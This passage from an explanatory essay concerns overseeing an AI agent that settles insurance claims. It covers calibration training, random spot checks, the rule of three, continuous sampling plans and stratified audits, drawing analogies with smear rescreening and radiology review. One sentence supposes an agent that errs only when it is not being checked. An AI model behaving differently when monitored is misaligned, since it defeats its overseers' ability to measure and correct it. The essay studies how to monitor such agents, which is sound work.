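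The last row, sensitivity, is less encouraging. It is the drop in a person's confidence from easy questions to hard ones, divided by the drop in their accuracy. Accuracy fell by about 24 points, and at a sensitivity of 0.30 a trained person's confidence would fall by only 7. Trained people were therefore still overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The two errors nearly cancelled out because the test was about as hard as the last round of training (67% right in both). Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede that the trained group may have been lucky in the difficulty of the test.

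All eight researchers were underconfident. They knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they apparently overcorrected. A course that only warns supervisors against trusting AI too much could likewise lead them to trust it too little, since they can't learn from a warning how large their own error is.

### Feedback on performance and teaching about the subject

Stone and Opel tested whether one kind of training could improve both calibration and discrimination. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students stated the probability that the work came from the later of two given periods. One group then received performance feedback, in which each student saw a graph of their own calibration, got two to five minutes of advice, mostly about avoiding extreme probabilities, and had to repeat the advice back. A second group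 attended a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 slides. A third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | Resolution, hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
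| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

In Stone and Opel's study, performance feedback reduced students' overconfidence but didn't help them tell the periods apart. The lecture raised accuracy on hard slides from 57% to 71% and improved resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects discrimination. But it didn't reduce overconfidence on hard slides, and it increased overconfidence on easy ones. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture stated its rules too absolutely, so students thought they had learned more than they had.

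The performance result is weaker than it looks in the table. Compared with the untrained group, the fall in overconfidence was barely statistically significant on hard slides and not significant on easy ones. It also came mostly from students no longer giving answers of 0% and 100%. Avoiding those extremes makes sense for a beginner in art history, but not for someone supervising an AI that is right 98% of the time. A claims supervisor who never puts the chance of an error below 10% will check every claim, including routine ones that aren't worth checking.

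Telling people how well they discriminate doesn't seem to help them improve. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions and gave different groups different kinds of feedback. According to Stone and Opel's summary, feedback on calibration improved calibration, but feedback on discrimination didn't improve anything.

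Showing a claims supervisor where the agent goes wrong, for instance on complex claims, is the equivalent of the art lecture. When there is time to check only some claims, this knowledge is far more useful than a calibration graph. But a supervisor who has just learned the agent's known weaknesses may feel too sure about everything else. Stone and Opel recommend giving people both kinds of training, which seems right here too.

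### An equation that people ignored

The experiments closest to supervising an AI are by Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Participants played lawyers predicting whether prospective jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. The jurors were real respondents to a national survey, and participants saw five facts about each, such as age and religious attendance. They could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, along with its confidence. They knew that it had been right 77% of the time on the people used to build it and might do slightly worse on new ones. (It got 74%.)

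In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then another 60. Half learned the true answer after each of the first 120. This outcome feedback made no clear difference to their overconfidence in the final 60. Among students with access to the equation, overconfidence was 11 points with feedback and 12 without. They consulted the equation on only 30% of trials with feedback and 43% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to the equation raised accuracy from about 61% to 65%, still well below what they would have scored by copying its answer every time.

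Stone and Opel suggest that the outcomes taught participants so little about themselves because feedback reduces overconfidence only if it shows people how well they are doing overall. They cite an experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues that used five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. People who learned the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident.

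In the second experiment, Sieck and Arkes gave all 148 participants outcome feedback and gave some of them calibration feedback as well. After the first 120 jurors, the calibration feedback group saw bar graphs comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, first overall, then for cases where they had agreed with the equation, and then for cases where they had disagreed. While looking at each graph, they had to say whether it showed overconfidence, underconfidence or good calibration. The calibration feedback had no clear effect on their later overconfidence or on how often they used the equation.

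A simpler intervention in the same experiment did change behaviour. Every 40 trials, some participants had to say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. These participants later consulted the equation on 39% to 48% of trials, compared with 26% to 29% for the others, but they were no less overconfident. Sieck and Arkes think the question may just have got them into the habit of looking at it.

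The third experiment tested the enhanced calibration feedback with 75 students. They first judged 60 jurors with no equation and no outcome feedback. Half of them then saw graphs of their confidence and accuracy, much as before, but now had to enter from memory their average confidence, their percentage correct, whether they had been over- or underconfident, and which way and how far they should adjust. They could go back to the graph, but they couldn't continue until every answer was right. They then got access to the equation for a new set of jurors.

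| | No calibration feedback | Enhanced feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on which they consulted the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Choices that matched it | 78% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |
| Accuracy when they disagreed with the equation | 25% | 20% |
| Their own estimate of that accuracy | 61% | 54% |

The enhanced version worked, but the extra questions may not have been the reason. Sieck and Arkes never compared the enhanced and ordinary versions within one experiment. Between the second and third experiments, they also dropped outcome feedback and began withholding the equation until the end. The ordinary version might have worked under those conditions too.

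Average confidence was 74% in both groups. The trained group was less overconfident because it was more accurate, and it was more accurate because it followed the equation more often, not more selectively. The averages imply that, out of every 100 jurors, untrained participants wrongly overrode the equation on about 17 and trained participants on about 10. But trained participants also followed about 23 wrong predictions, compared with 20 for untrained participants. The averages are rounded, so this last difference may not be real, but there is no sign that training reduced over-reliance.

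Participants were right to learn to follow the equation more, because it was more accurate than they were. With an aid less accurate than they were, the same training could have made them less accurate. The training also corrects people who rely too little on an aid, and supervisors of current AI agents may not have that problem. The analysts who worked with Anthropic's coding agent sided with it on 86% of the analytical decisions, and making them doubt themselves more would hardly have made them more independent.

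### An hour of training and a year of forecasts

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. The best evidence over longer periods comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as the UN General Assembly recognising a Palestinian state by a given date. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people over three tournament years of about nine months each.

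The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training before they began. The training covered thinking in probabilities and frequencies, warned against overconfidence, and included a test on which people rated their confidence in each answer and then learned how accurate they had been. Overconfidence averaged 4.3 points without training and 2.0 with it among people who forecast alone, and 2.8 without training and 0.7 with it among those who worked in online teams.

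The effect of the short course didn't fade during the year. This is the strongest evidence that the benefit of such training can last, but all the forecasters also received regular Brier scores and saw their names on a leaderboard. Moore and colleagues say this feedback may have helped preserve the benefit, and we can't tell from their data what would have happened without it. Feedback alone doesn't seem to have done much, since people with two or three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one.

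Training also improved accuracy in a four-year comparison of trained and untrained forecasters (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). It improved Brier scores by 10% to 12% in the first two years and 6% to 7% in the last two. In the first year, the average was 0.38 after probability training and 0.42 without it, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. Having taken part before didn't help by itself, but people who updated their forecasts on each question more often did better.

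In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which of the course's principles they had used. Those who ticked "comparison classes", meaning that they had looked at how often similar events happened in the past, made more accurate forecasts. Chang and colleagues can't say that this principle caused the improvement, because forecasters chose when to use it and may have chosen easier questions. The habit is still promising for supervisors, who can check how often the agent has been wrong on similar claims if someone has audited those claims.

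Even shorter training may help. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of their training, which took under 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. They call the study exploratory, and the result comes from matching similar students after the fact, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

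All of these gains come from questions that people got right perhaps 55% to 80% of the time, where being off by two points hardly matters. If an agent's true error rate is 2%, a supervisor who is off by two points may believe that it never fails. Forecasters in the tournament did worst at the confident end of the scale. They said they were certain in about 8% of forecasts but were right in only 84% of those, and accuracy dropped off near certainty in the trained groups too. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees did much better, but 4% of the answers they were sure of were wrong, which is well above the insurer's threshold for checking.

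### From judging oneself to judging an AI

The case for giving supervisors this kind of training depends on calibration being a general skill. If it is, someone who learns to turn a feeling of certainty about their own answers into an accurate probability should be able to do the same for an AI's answers.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results are evidence against the idea that training people to judge their own accuracy would also improve their judgments of an AI's. Their training failed to transfer to two other tasks, even though the trainee and the skill of stating probabilities stayed the same. Trainees seem to have learned a correction of a particular size, suited to a particular level of difficulty. A person who overestimates their own accuracy by ten points may overestimate the AI's by two, or underestimate it. Subtracting ten points from both estimates would then correct their estimate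 of themselves but make their estimate of the AI worse.

People also judge their own answers and an AI's answers on different evidence. They can notice when they themselves hesitated or guessed, but with an AI they see only the finished answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Calibration feedback on people's own answers doesn't teach them to discount a fluent explanation.

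Sieck and Arkes's third experiment comes close to a direct test. After it ended, participants estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. The trained group's estimate was 54%. Because there were only two possible answers, this implies that the equation was right in the other 46% of disagreements, but it was right in about 80%. The untrained group was just as far off. The trained participants had studied a graph of their own overconfidence until they could recite it, and they knew roughly how accurate the equation was, but they still misjudged it badly when they disagreed with it, which is when the judgement mattered.

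The method does seem to transfer. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for an overconfident AI within 50 trials because the feedback was about that AI. An insurer could train supervisors in a similar way, using old claims whose correct settlements it knows. The supervisor would estimate the chance that the agent got each claim wrong, then see a graph comparing those estimates with how often the agent was actually wrong.

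With a 2% error rate, though, 200 old claims would contain about four errors, far too few for a useful graph. The insurer could choose a practice set in which half the settlements are wrong, but then the supervisor would learn to expect errors everywhere. The correction for this is simple if wrong settlements in the practice set look like those in real work. If the supervisor has learned to state a well-calibrated probability $p$ on the practice set, the right probability $p'$ for the same kind of claim in real work is given by

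$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{0.02/0.98}{0.50/0.50}$$

A claim that deserved a 90% chance of error in the practice cases deserves only about 16% in real work, and the 1.5% threshold for checking in real work corresponds to about 43% in the practice cases. Few people could do this conversion in their heads, so the insurer's software would have to do it. The conversion also requires the true error rate, which the course can't supply.

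### What is left months after the course

Two years after the training experiments, Lichtenstein had become more doubtful about them. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They show that a person who learns the outcome of every earlier event can always expect to be calibrated. Without those outcomes, a person making a series of similar judgements can expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

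From the supervisor's point of view, an agent's errors are not independent, because they share an error rate that the supervisor doesn't know. Suppose the supervisor thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The supervisor should then give any single claim a 3% chance of being wrong. But over many claims, about 1% or 5% will be wrong, so the supervisor knows in advance that 3% will turn out to be badly calibrated. Learning which claims were wrong would move the estimate towards the true rate, but without that information a supervisor who reasons perfectly can stay at 3% for years. A course in probability doesn't help with this, because it provides no information about the particular agent.

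A course can teach some lasting habits that don't depend on the agent, such as stating beliefs as numbers and starting from how often similar cases went wrong. The tournament results suggest that such habits can last at least nine months when someone keeps scoring the forecasts. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up suggests that a correction to people's confidence may last even without scoring, but the trainees were still judging their own knowledge, which had probably changed little in a year.

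An AI can change much more than that. Suppose the insurer's course teaches, correctly, that the agent gets 11% of complex claims wrong and 1% of routine ones. Four months later, a new version gets 3% of complex claims wrong and 2% of routine ones. A supervisor who remembers the course perfectly will keep checking only the 1,000 complex claims. That finds 30 errors and misses 180, for a total cost of 78,000 dollars a month. Both rates are now above the threshold, so checking everything would cost only 60,000. Remembering the course well would therefore prolong a loss of 18,000 dollars a month.

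## Estimating an error rate from random spot checks

A supervisor who learned the agent's old error rates needs the new ones, which the insurer can estimate with random spot checks. Each month, it could pick some settled claims at random and have experienced adjusters determine the correct answer for each. The share the agent got wrong estimates its error rate on all 10,000 claims.

Random spot checks avoid the bias of relying on complaints. An overpayment that no claimant would report is as likely to be selected as an underpayment that ends in court, so the sample contains both kinds of error in roughly the proportions in which the agent makes them. Chance still affects the result, but statisticians can calculate by how much.

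Studies of cervical cancer screening show how much a measured error rate depends on which cases are rechecked. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review by the US public health agency, lists studies in which laboratories rechecked smears they had first reported as negative. One state laboratory found abnormal cells in 0.7% of a random sample, in 1.5% of smears from high-risk patients, and in 13.6% of smears from people who were diagnosed with serious disease within the next five years. In another study, the figure was 94% for 17 smears taken before such a diagnosis. Only the random sample estimates the error rate for negative smears in general. An insurer that investigates only the claims that end in court will likewise overestimate the error rate for its claims in general.

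The error rate also depends on the denominator. At the state laboratory, the same missed abnormal smears made up 0.7% of negative reports but roughly 9% to 12% of all abnormal smears.

### What makes a sample random

Every output must have a chance of selection, including those that no person sees. If the agent pays small claims automatically and the insurer samples only from the files in a supervisor's queue, the estimate leaves out the automatic payments. The US regulation on cervical smears (eCFR, the online federal code) requires a second look at 10% of the cases that human screeners called negative. For automated screening devices, it requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions and any other applicable requirements. According to guidance from CMS (2025), the federal agency that oversees these laboratories, some devices remove a share of slides from the workload. An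 insurer that copied the rule for human screeners would never sample the claims its agent settles alone.

Nobody whose work affects the outputs should know in advance which ones will be checked. CMS says that screeners should not know which slides will be rechecked, since they could take extra care over those. In a claims office, staff might tidy up a file they know an auditor will open, or a developer might tune the agent on the types of claim that auditors always pick. The insurer can prevent both by drawing the sample after the agent has decided the claims but before the insurer pays them.

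The insurer also has to decide whether to count errors per action or per claim. Suppose that settling a claim takes 20 separate actions, such as reading an invoice or looking up a policy limit, and that the agent gets each action wrong 0.1% of the time, independently. About 2% of claims will then contain a mistake, so an audit of claims would find an error rate about 20 times as high as an audit of actions would. The 400-dollar loss comes from a wrong settlement, so the insurer should count claims. CMS similarly requires laboratories to review all the slides from any case they select.

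The adjusters then have to check every claim in the sample. A random sample of 200 claims will contain about 20 complex ones, of which the agent gets 11% wrong, and 180 routine ones, of which it gets 1% wrong. That makes about four errors, or 2%. If busy adjusters set the complex claims aside, they will find about two errors in 180 claims. The estimate will then be 1%, which is below the 1.5% threshold for checking.

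### What 200 checks can show

Suppose the adjusters check all 200 claims and find 4 errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55% to 5.0%. The interval excludes true rates that would make this result surprising. If the true rate were 5.0%, a sample of 200 would contain four or fewer errors only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.55%, the sample would contain four or more errors about as rarely.

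The interval includes the 1.5% threshold, so this sample can't tell the insurer whether it should check every claim. More checks help slowly, because the standard error, the typical size of the luck in the estimate, shrinks only with the square root of the number of checks $n$:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a 2% error rate, the standard error is about 1 percentage point with 200 checks and half a point with 800. To narrow the 95% interval to half a point either side of 2%, the insurer would need about 3,000 checks, which would cost 18,000 dollars. About 2,300 would be enough to estimate the rate for this month's claims alone, because the sample would be a large part of them. For small samples, the total number of claims hardly matters, so an estimate from 200 checks is almost as precise for a million claims as for 10,000.

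Spot checks can also stop wrong payments if adjusters finish them before the insurer pays, and the prevented losses offset some or all of the sample's cost. At a 2% error rate, 200 checks cost 1,200 dollars and prevent an average of 1,600 dollars in losses. If the true rate were 0.5%, they would prevent an average of only 400 dollars, and the insurer would pay a net 800 dollars for the information.

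Modest samples are better at revealing large differences. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a new version of the agent has doubled the error rate from 2% to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real doubling. With $p_0$ as the old rate and $p_1$ as the new one, the number of checks it needs is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

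The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The insurer would raise the alarm if it found 13 or more errors in the 390 claims. The checks would cost $2,340, while an unnoticed doubling of the error rate would cost an extra $80,000 a month. If the insurer repeats the test every month, its chance of at least one false alarm during the year will be higher than 5%.

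The same test becomes impractical when errors are rare. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% would take about 8,000 checks, most of the month's claims.

### When a sample contains no errors

A sample with no errors gives an estimate of zero, which is almost certainly too low. A better question is how high the true rate could be. If it is $p$, the chance that $n$ random checks all come out right is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

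$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. If 300 checks find no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without an error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has come to harm. It credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

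Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that people have wrongly used 3 as an upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. The rule limits the underlying rate, but the number of events in a sample also varies by chance. If the true rate is 1%, the next 300 claims will contain more than three errors about 35% of the time.

An upper limit can also lead to bad decisions if a cautious supervisor uses it as an estimate. Suppose 150 checks find no errors, so the limit is 2%. A supervisor who uses 2% to be safe will check every claim, for 60,000 dollars a month. But a supervisor who started with an estimate of 5%, weighted as 20 checks, should now estimate 1/170, or about 0.6%. At that rate, checking nothing costs only about 24,000 dollars a month. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue more generally in *The Role of Informative Priors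 in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because conservative figures may backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against starting beliefs meant to express no opinion, because different versions can give conflicting advice. After 50 clean checks, a supervisor who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would estimate 1.9%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1.0%. A supervisor using the first estimate would check everything, while one using the second would check nothing. They recommend using all the available information to form the starting belief. For the insurer, that information might include audits of the previous version.

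### Errors too rare to sample

By the rule of three, the insurer needs $3L/c$ checks that find no errors to show that the error rate is below the checking threshold of $c/L$, where $c$ is the cost of a check and $L$ is the cost of an error. Those checks cost $3L$ in total, so however cheap each one is, the insurer has to spend three times the cost of one error to show that it can safely stop checking. If a check costs 6 dollars and an error costs 400, that is 200 checks and 1,200 dollars, which the insurer can easily afford.

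Suppose the agent could also make a mistake that costs a million dollars, such as releasing thousands of claimants' medical records. To show that these mistakes are rare enough to leave unchecked, the adjusters would have to check 500,000 claims without finding a single such mistake, at a cost of 3 million dollars. Even if they checked every claim, this would take more than four years, and the insurer would probably have replaced the agent by then. If the agent made ten of these mistakes a month, 200 random checks would have an 82% chance of missing all of them.

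A practical number of random checks can therefore show that common errors are tolerable, but not that serious errors are very rare. To guard against serious errors, the insurer would have to check the riskiest actions more often or stop the agent from taking them on its own.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A sample of fixed size takes no account of what the checks find. In 1943, H. F. Dodge published a plan for factory production that does. As Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, describes it, the plan aims to hold the share of defective units in accepted output down to some low figure. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out the steps:

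1. Check every unit until $i$ in a row are right.
2. Then check only a fraction $f$ of the units.
3. On finding an error, go back to step 1.

If each output is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the share of outputs that the plan checks in the long run is

$$F = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

The share of errors that remain is $p(1-F)$, assuming that every check finds the error and someone corrects it. For claims, with $i=50$ and $f=0.1$, the results are:

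| Agent's error rate | Share of claims checked | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 6% | 71% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

When the agent makes more errors, the adjusters find them sooner and spend longer in full checking. As long as the errors are independent, the error rate after checking therefore never averages more than about 2.2%, however often the agent errs. This ceiling is called the average outgoing quality limit.

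The plan controls errors but does not minimise cost. At a 2% error rate, the insurer would pay about 14,000 dollars for checks and lose about 61,000 to the remaining errors. The total of 75,000 is a little better than checking nothing (80,000) and much worse than checking everything (60,000).

### When errors come in clusters

Dodge assumed that the process was in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman define this in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* to mean that every item has the same probability of error, independent of the other items. An AI agent can easily break both conditions. If a hospital changes its invoice format, the agent may misread every invoice from that hospital until someone notices.

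Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a ceiling on the error rate without assuming that errors are independent, but the ceiling is higher. The worst case for the insurer is an agent that makes no errors during full checking and only errors during sampling. On average, nine wrong settlements would get through before a check caught the tenth. Fifty correct ones would follow under full checking, and then the cycle would repeat. Nine errors in every 60 claims is 15%, about seven times the ceiling for independent errors. This pattern could happen only by a strange coincidence or if the agent's behaviour depended on whether someone was checking it.

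The plan can work better when errors cluster in a more ordinary way. Suppose all 200 of the month's errors fall on one bad day, when the agent settles 500 claims. About nine errors get through before a random check finds one. The adjusters then check every claim for the rest of the day and catch nearly all the other errors. But the raw results would overstate the month's error rate. The adjusters would have found about 191 errors in about 1,470 checks, or 13%, when the true rate was 2%. Because the plan checks far more claims on bad days than on good ones, an estimate has to give each randomly sampled claim more weight than each claim from full checking.

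Clustered errors do not bias a sample drawn claim by claim at random from the whole month, because each claim is equally likely to be chosen, whichever day it came from. They can badly mislead an insurer that saves effort by checking 200 claims from a single day. If all the errors fall on one of the month's 20 working days, an insurer that picks a day at random has a 95% chance of finding none. The rule of three would then wrongly suggest that the month's error rate was at most 1.5%.

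### Rescreening cervical smears

American laboratories have for decades used random checks on the people who screen smears under a microscope for abnormal cells. A federal rule requires a suitably qualified colleague to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative before the laboratory reports the results. Laboratories whose only readers are pathologists qualified as technical supervisors are exempt, but they still need some other programme for detecting errors.

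Human rescreening of Pap tests meets most of the conditions for a good random sample, but it has produced poor estimates because the second screening misses most of the errors. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed 25,124 slides from a trial of AutoPap, an automated screening system. Human rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides it was supposed to catch, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. The 73% is imprecise because human rescreening found only 11 cases, but AutoPap found 80 and missed 34%. They conclude that laboratories can't use routine human rescreening to calculate how often their screeners miss abnormal slides.

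*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most laboratories said their screeners caught well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. Poor rescreening could account for most of that gap. Suppose screeners find 400 of 500 abnormal smears and miss 100. A random tenth of the smears they called negative contains about 10 of the misses, and a second look that catches 27% of those finds about 2.7 on average. The laboratory would then estimate about 27 misses in total and conclude that its screeners catch 94% of abnormal smears, when they actually catch 80%.

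The second look is probably harder than the first, because the first screener has already missed any abnormal slides that reach it, nearly all the other slides are negative, and the checker knows what the first screener concluded. An adjuster who reads the agent's decision before checking a claim is in much the same position. If the insurer's adjusters caught only 27% of errors, they would find about one error in 200 claims instead of four, and estimate an error rate of 0.5%. The confidence interval doesn't account for missed errors, so more checks would only narrow it around the wrong figure.

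Rapid prescreening helps by putting a quick check first. One person scans every slide for about a minute, then a second person screens it fully without knowing the first result. A pathologist settles disagreements. The prescreeners also see the abnormal slides that full screening catches, so the laboratory can measure what share of those they notice. If they notice half, the laboratory doubles the number of full-screening misses they found to estimate the total. In the study by Renshaw and colleagues, a Montreal laboratory used this method on 51,792 smears and estimated that its screeners caught 85% of abnormal ones in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%.

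They also tested an indicator that takes less work to measure, the share of slides that each screener marked as abnormal. Among 11 screeners in the first period, it correlated strongly with how many abnormal slides they caught (0.83). Among 15 in the second period, the correlation was only 0.28, and it disappeared in a selected group who together caught 95% of abnormal slides. Good screeners make so few mistakes that the mistakes hardly affect how many slides they mark as abnormal. An insurer that monitors an accurate AI agent by counting how many claims it rejects may have the same problem.

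Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, compared three methods of finding missed cases in 6,135 smears in Brazil. Random review of 10% of the negatives found 7 missed cases, review of high-risk patients found 32, and rapid prescreening of every smear found 132 in only twice the time the random review took. A random sample doesn't need to find most of the errors to estimate their rate. But the reported figures imply that routine screening missed about 180 cases, so the random tenth should have contained about 18, and the review found only 7.

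Another remedy is to hide from the reviewers which slides are under suspicion. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, audited negative smears from Polish women who later developed cervical cancer. They added two decoy slides for each smear. Three experienced pathologists read all the slides independently, and at least two had to agree for a result to count.

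The American rule also makes laboratories' error rates hard to compare, because the 10% must include some high-risk patients. In a College of American Pathologists survey, *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (2025), 78% of laboratories counted patients with an untreated abnormal result in the previous year as high-risk, and 67% counted those with a recent abnormal biopsy. Two laboratories with equally good screeners could report different error rates because they included different numbers of high-risk cases. An insurer that wants to check risky claims as well as random ones should report the two sets of results separately.

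### Peer review in radiology

More than 10,000 radiologists have taken part in RADPEER, an American College of Radiology programme for checking one another's work. A radiologist reading a patient's new scan also looks at the previous one and scores the colleague's report on it. A score of 1 means agreement, and 4 means the colleague missed a diagnosis that radiologists should almost always make.

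*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes a Canadian practice where software picked cases at random for peer review. Reviewers scored 1,705 reports and found clinically significant errors in 10 (0.6%). Earlier studies using the same scale reported rates between 0.2% and 3.0%.

Other ways of comparing readings produce far more disagreement. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* cites three studies of CT scans of injured patients in which two readings differed in 26% to 37% of cases. In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, a study of 1,250 CT scans, consultants' final reports differed from trainees' provisional ones in 14% of cases, and 6% were major differences. Much of this gap arises because the Canadian trial left out CT scans, trainees are less experienced than the colleagues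 whom RADPEER reviews, and many of the differences were trivial. In one of the three studies of injured patients, the second reading changed care for only 2.3% of patients.

But there is also evidence that reviewers under-report disagreement. In the Canadian trial, they gave a score of 2, for an understandable miss, to only 0.1% of reports, compared with 1.4% to 3.6% in earlier studies. O'Keeffe and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the mix of scans, but they suspect that some reviewers recorded agreement despite minor objections. They cite a study in which comments attached to scores of 1 contained criticisms that should have led to a 2. At another institution, individual radiologists' rates for a score of 2 ranged from 0% to 7.3%, so the audit result may depend heavily on who reviews.

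Reviewers usually know what the first radiologist concluded and may know who that radiologist was. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* warns that reviewers may be biased if, for example, they work for the person under review. It also notes that reviewing 5% of just five types of examination would take a skilled radiologist more than 60 hours a year.

Time pressure also affects which cases get reviewed. In ordinary RADPEER reviews, busy radiologists skip some cases, probably the most complex ones. The Canadian software didn't let reviewers choose their cases, but they still left 24% of the assigned cases undone, and one radiologist left 74%. If 3% of the unreviewed reports contained a significant error, the true rate would be about 1.2%, twice the published figure.

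An adjuster may be reluctant to contradict a manager who chose the AI agent or a supervisor who approved its decision. The insurer can reduce this pressure by hiding the agent's decision until the adjuster has settled the claim. It should also have two adjusters settle some of the same claims separately. If they disagree on 3% of claims, an audit that finds the agent wrong on 2% may reflect differences between adjusters as much as mistakes by the agent.

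## Checking risky cases more often, and using a second model to help

A random sample of 200 claims contains only about 20 complex ones, although complex claims account for 110 of the agent's 200 monthly errors. The insurer can learn more about complex claims, and stop more wrong payments, by checking them more often than routine ones. But uneven checking distorts the raw error count, so the insurer has to correct it before using it to judge the agent.

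### Sampling each type of claim separately

In stratified sampling, an auditor divides the cases into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose adjusters check 100 of the 9,000 routine claims and 100 of the 1,000 complex ones. If the agent gets 1% of routine claims and 11% of complex ones wrong, the adjusters will find about 1 error in the routine sample and 11 in the complex one. Their combined error rate is about 12 in 200, or 6%, which is three times the true rate of 2%.

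Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all claims gives the right answer: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. Put another way, each checked routine claim stands for 90 claims and each checked complex claim for 10, so the 12 errors stand for 90 + 110 = 200. The same idea works when every claim has its own probability of selection $\pi_i$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{checked } i}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

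Here $N$ is the number of claims, and $e_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ was wrong and 0 if it was right.

For the same 1,200 dollars, these checks prevent 4,800 dollars in losses on average, compared with 1,600 for a simple random sample. They also estimate the error rate on complex claims much more precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 19% with 11 errors in 100 checks, but would be 1% to 32% with 2 errors in 20.

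The standard error of the overall rate falls only from 0.99 to 0.95 percentage points. An insurer that cares mainly about the overall rate should use Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. The insurer would then check about 148 routine and 52 complex claims, for a standard error of 0.85 points, which would otherwise take about 270 simple random checks. The calculation needs rough error rates, which last month's audit can supply.

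A supervisor who sees only the raw audit results will think the agent is worse than it is. The supervisor who started with an estimate of 5%, weighted as if it came from 20 cases, would raise it to 13/220, or 5.9%, after hearing of 12 errors in 200 checks. Anyone who applies that figure to every claim will check the routine ones too, spending $54,000 a month to prevent $36,000 in losses. The raw error rate also changes when auditors change the mix of claims they check. If they shift 50 checks from routine to complex claims, it rises from 6% to 8.5%, even though the agent is no worse.

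Weighting can't help with claims that have no chance of selection, because no checked claim represents them. Suppose the insurer never audits 2,000 small claims that the agent pays automatically, and estimates that the other 8,000 contain 190 errors. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.9%, if all the small payments are right, to 21.9%, if they are all wrong. Giving each small claim a 1 in 500 chance of selection would make an estimate possible, but it would vary widely from month to month. Adjusters would check about four small claims a month, and each error they found would add 500 errors, or 5 points, to the estimate.

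### Adding a judge model

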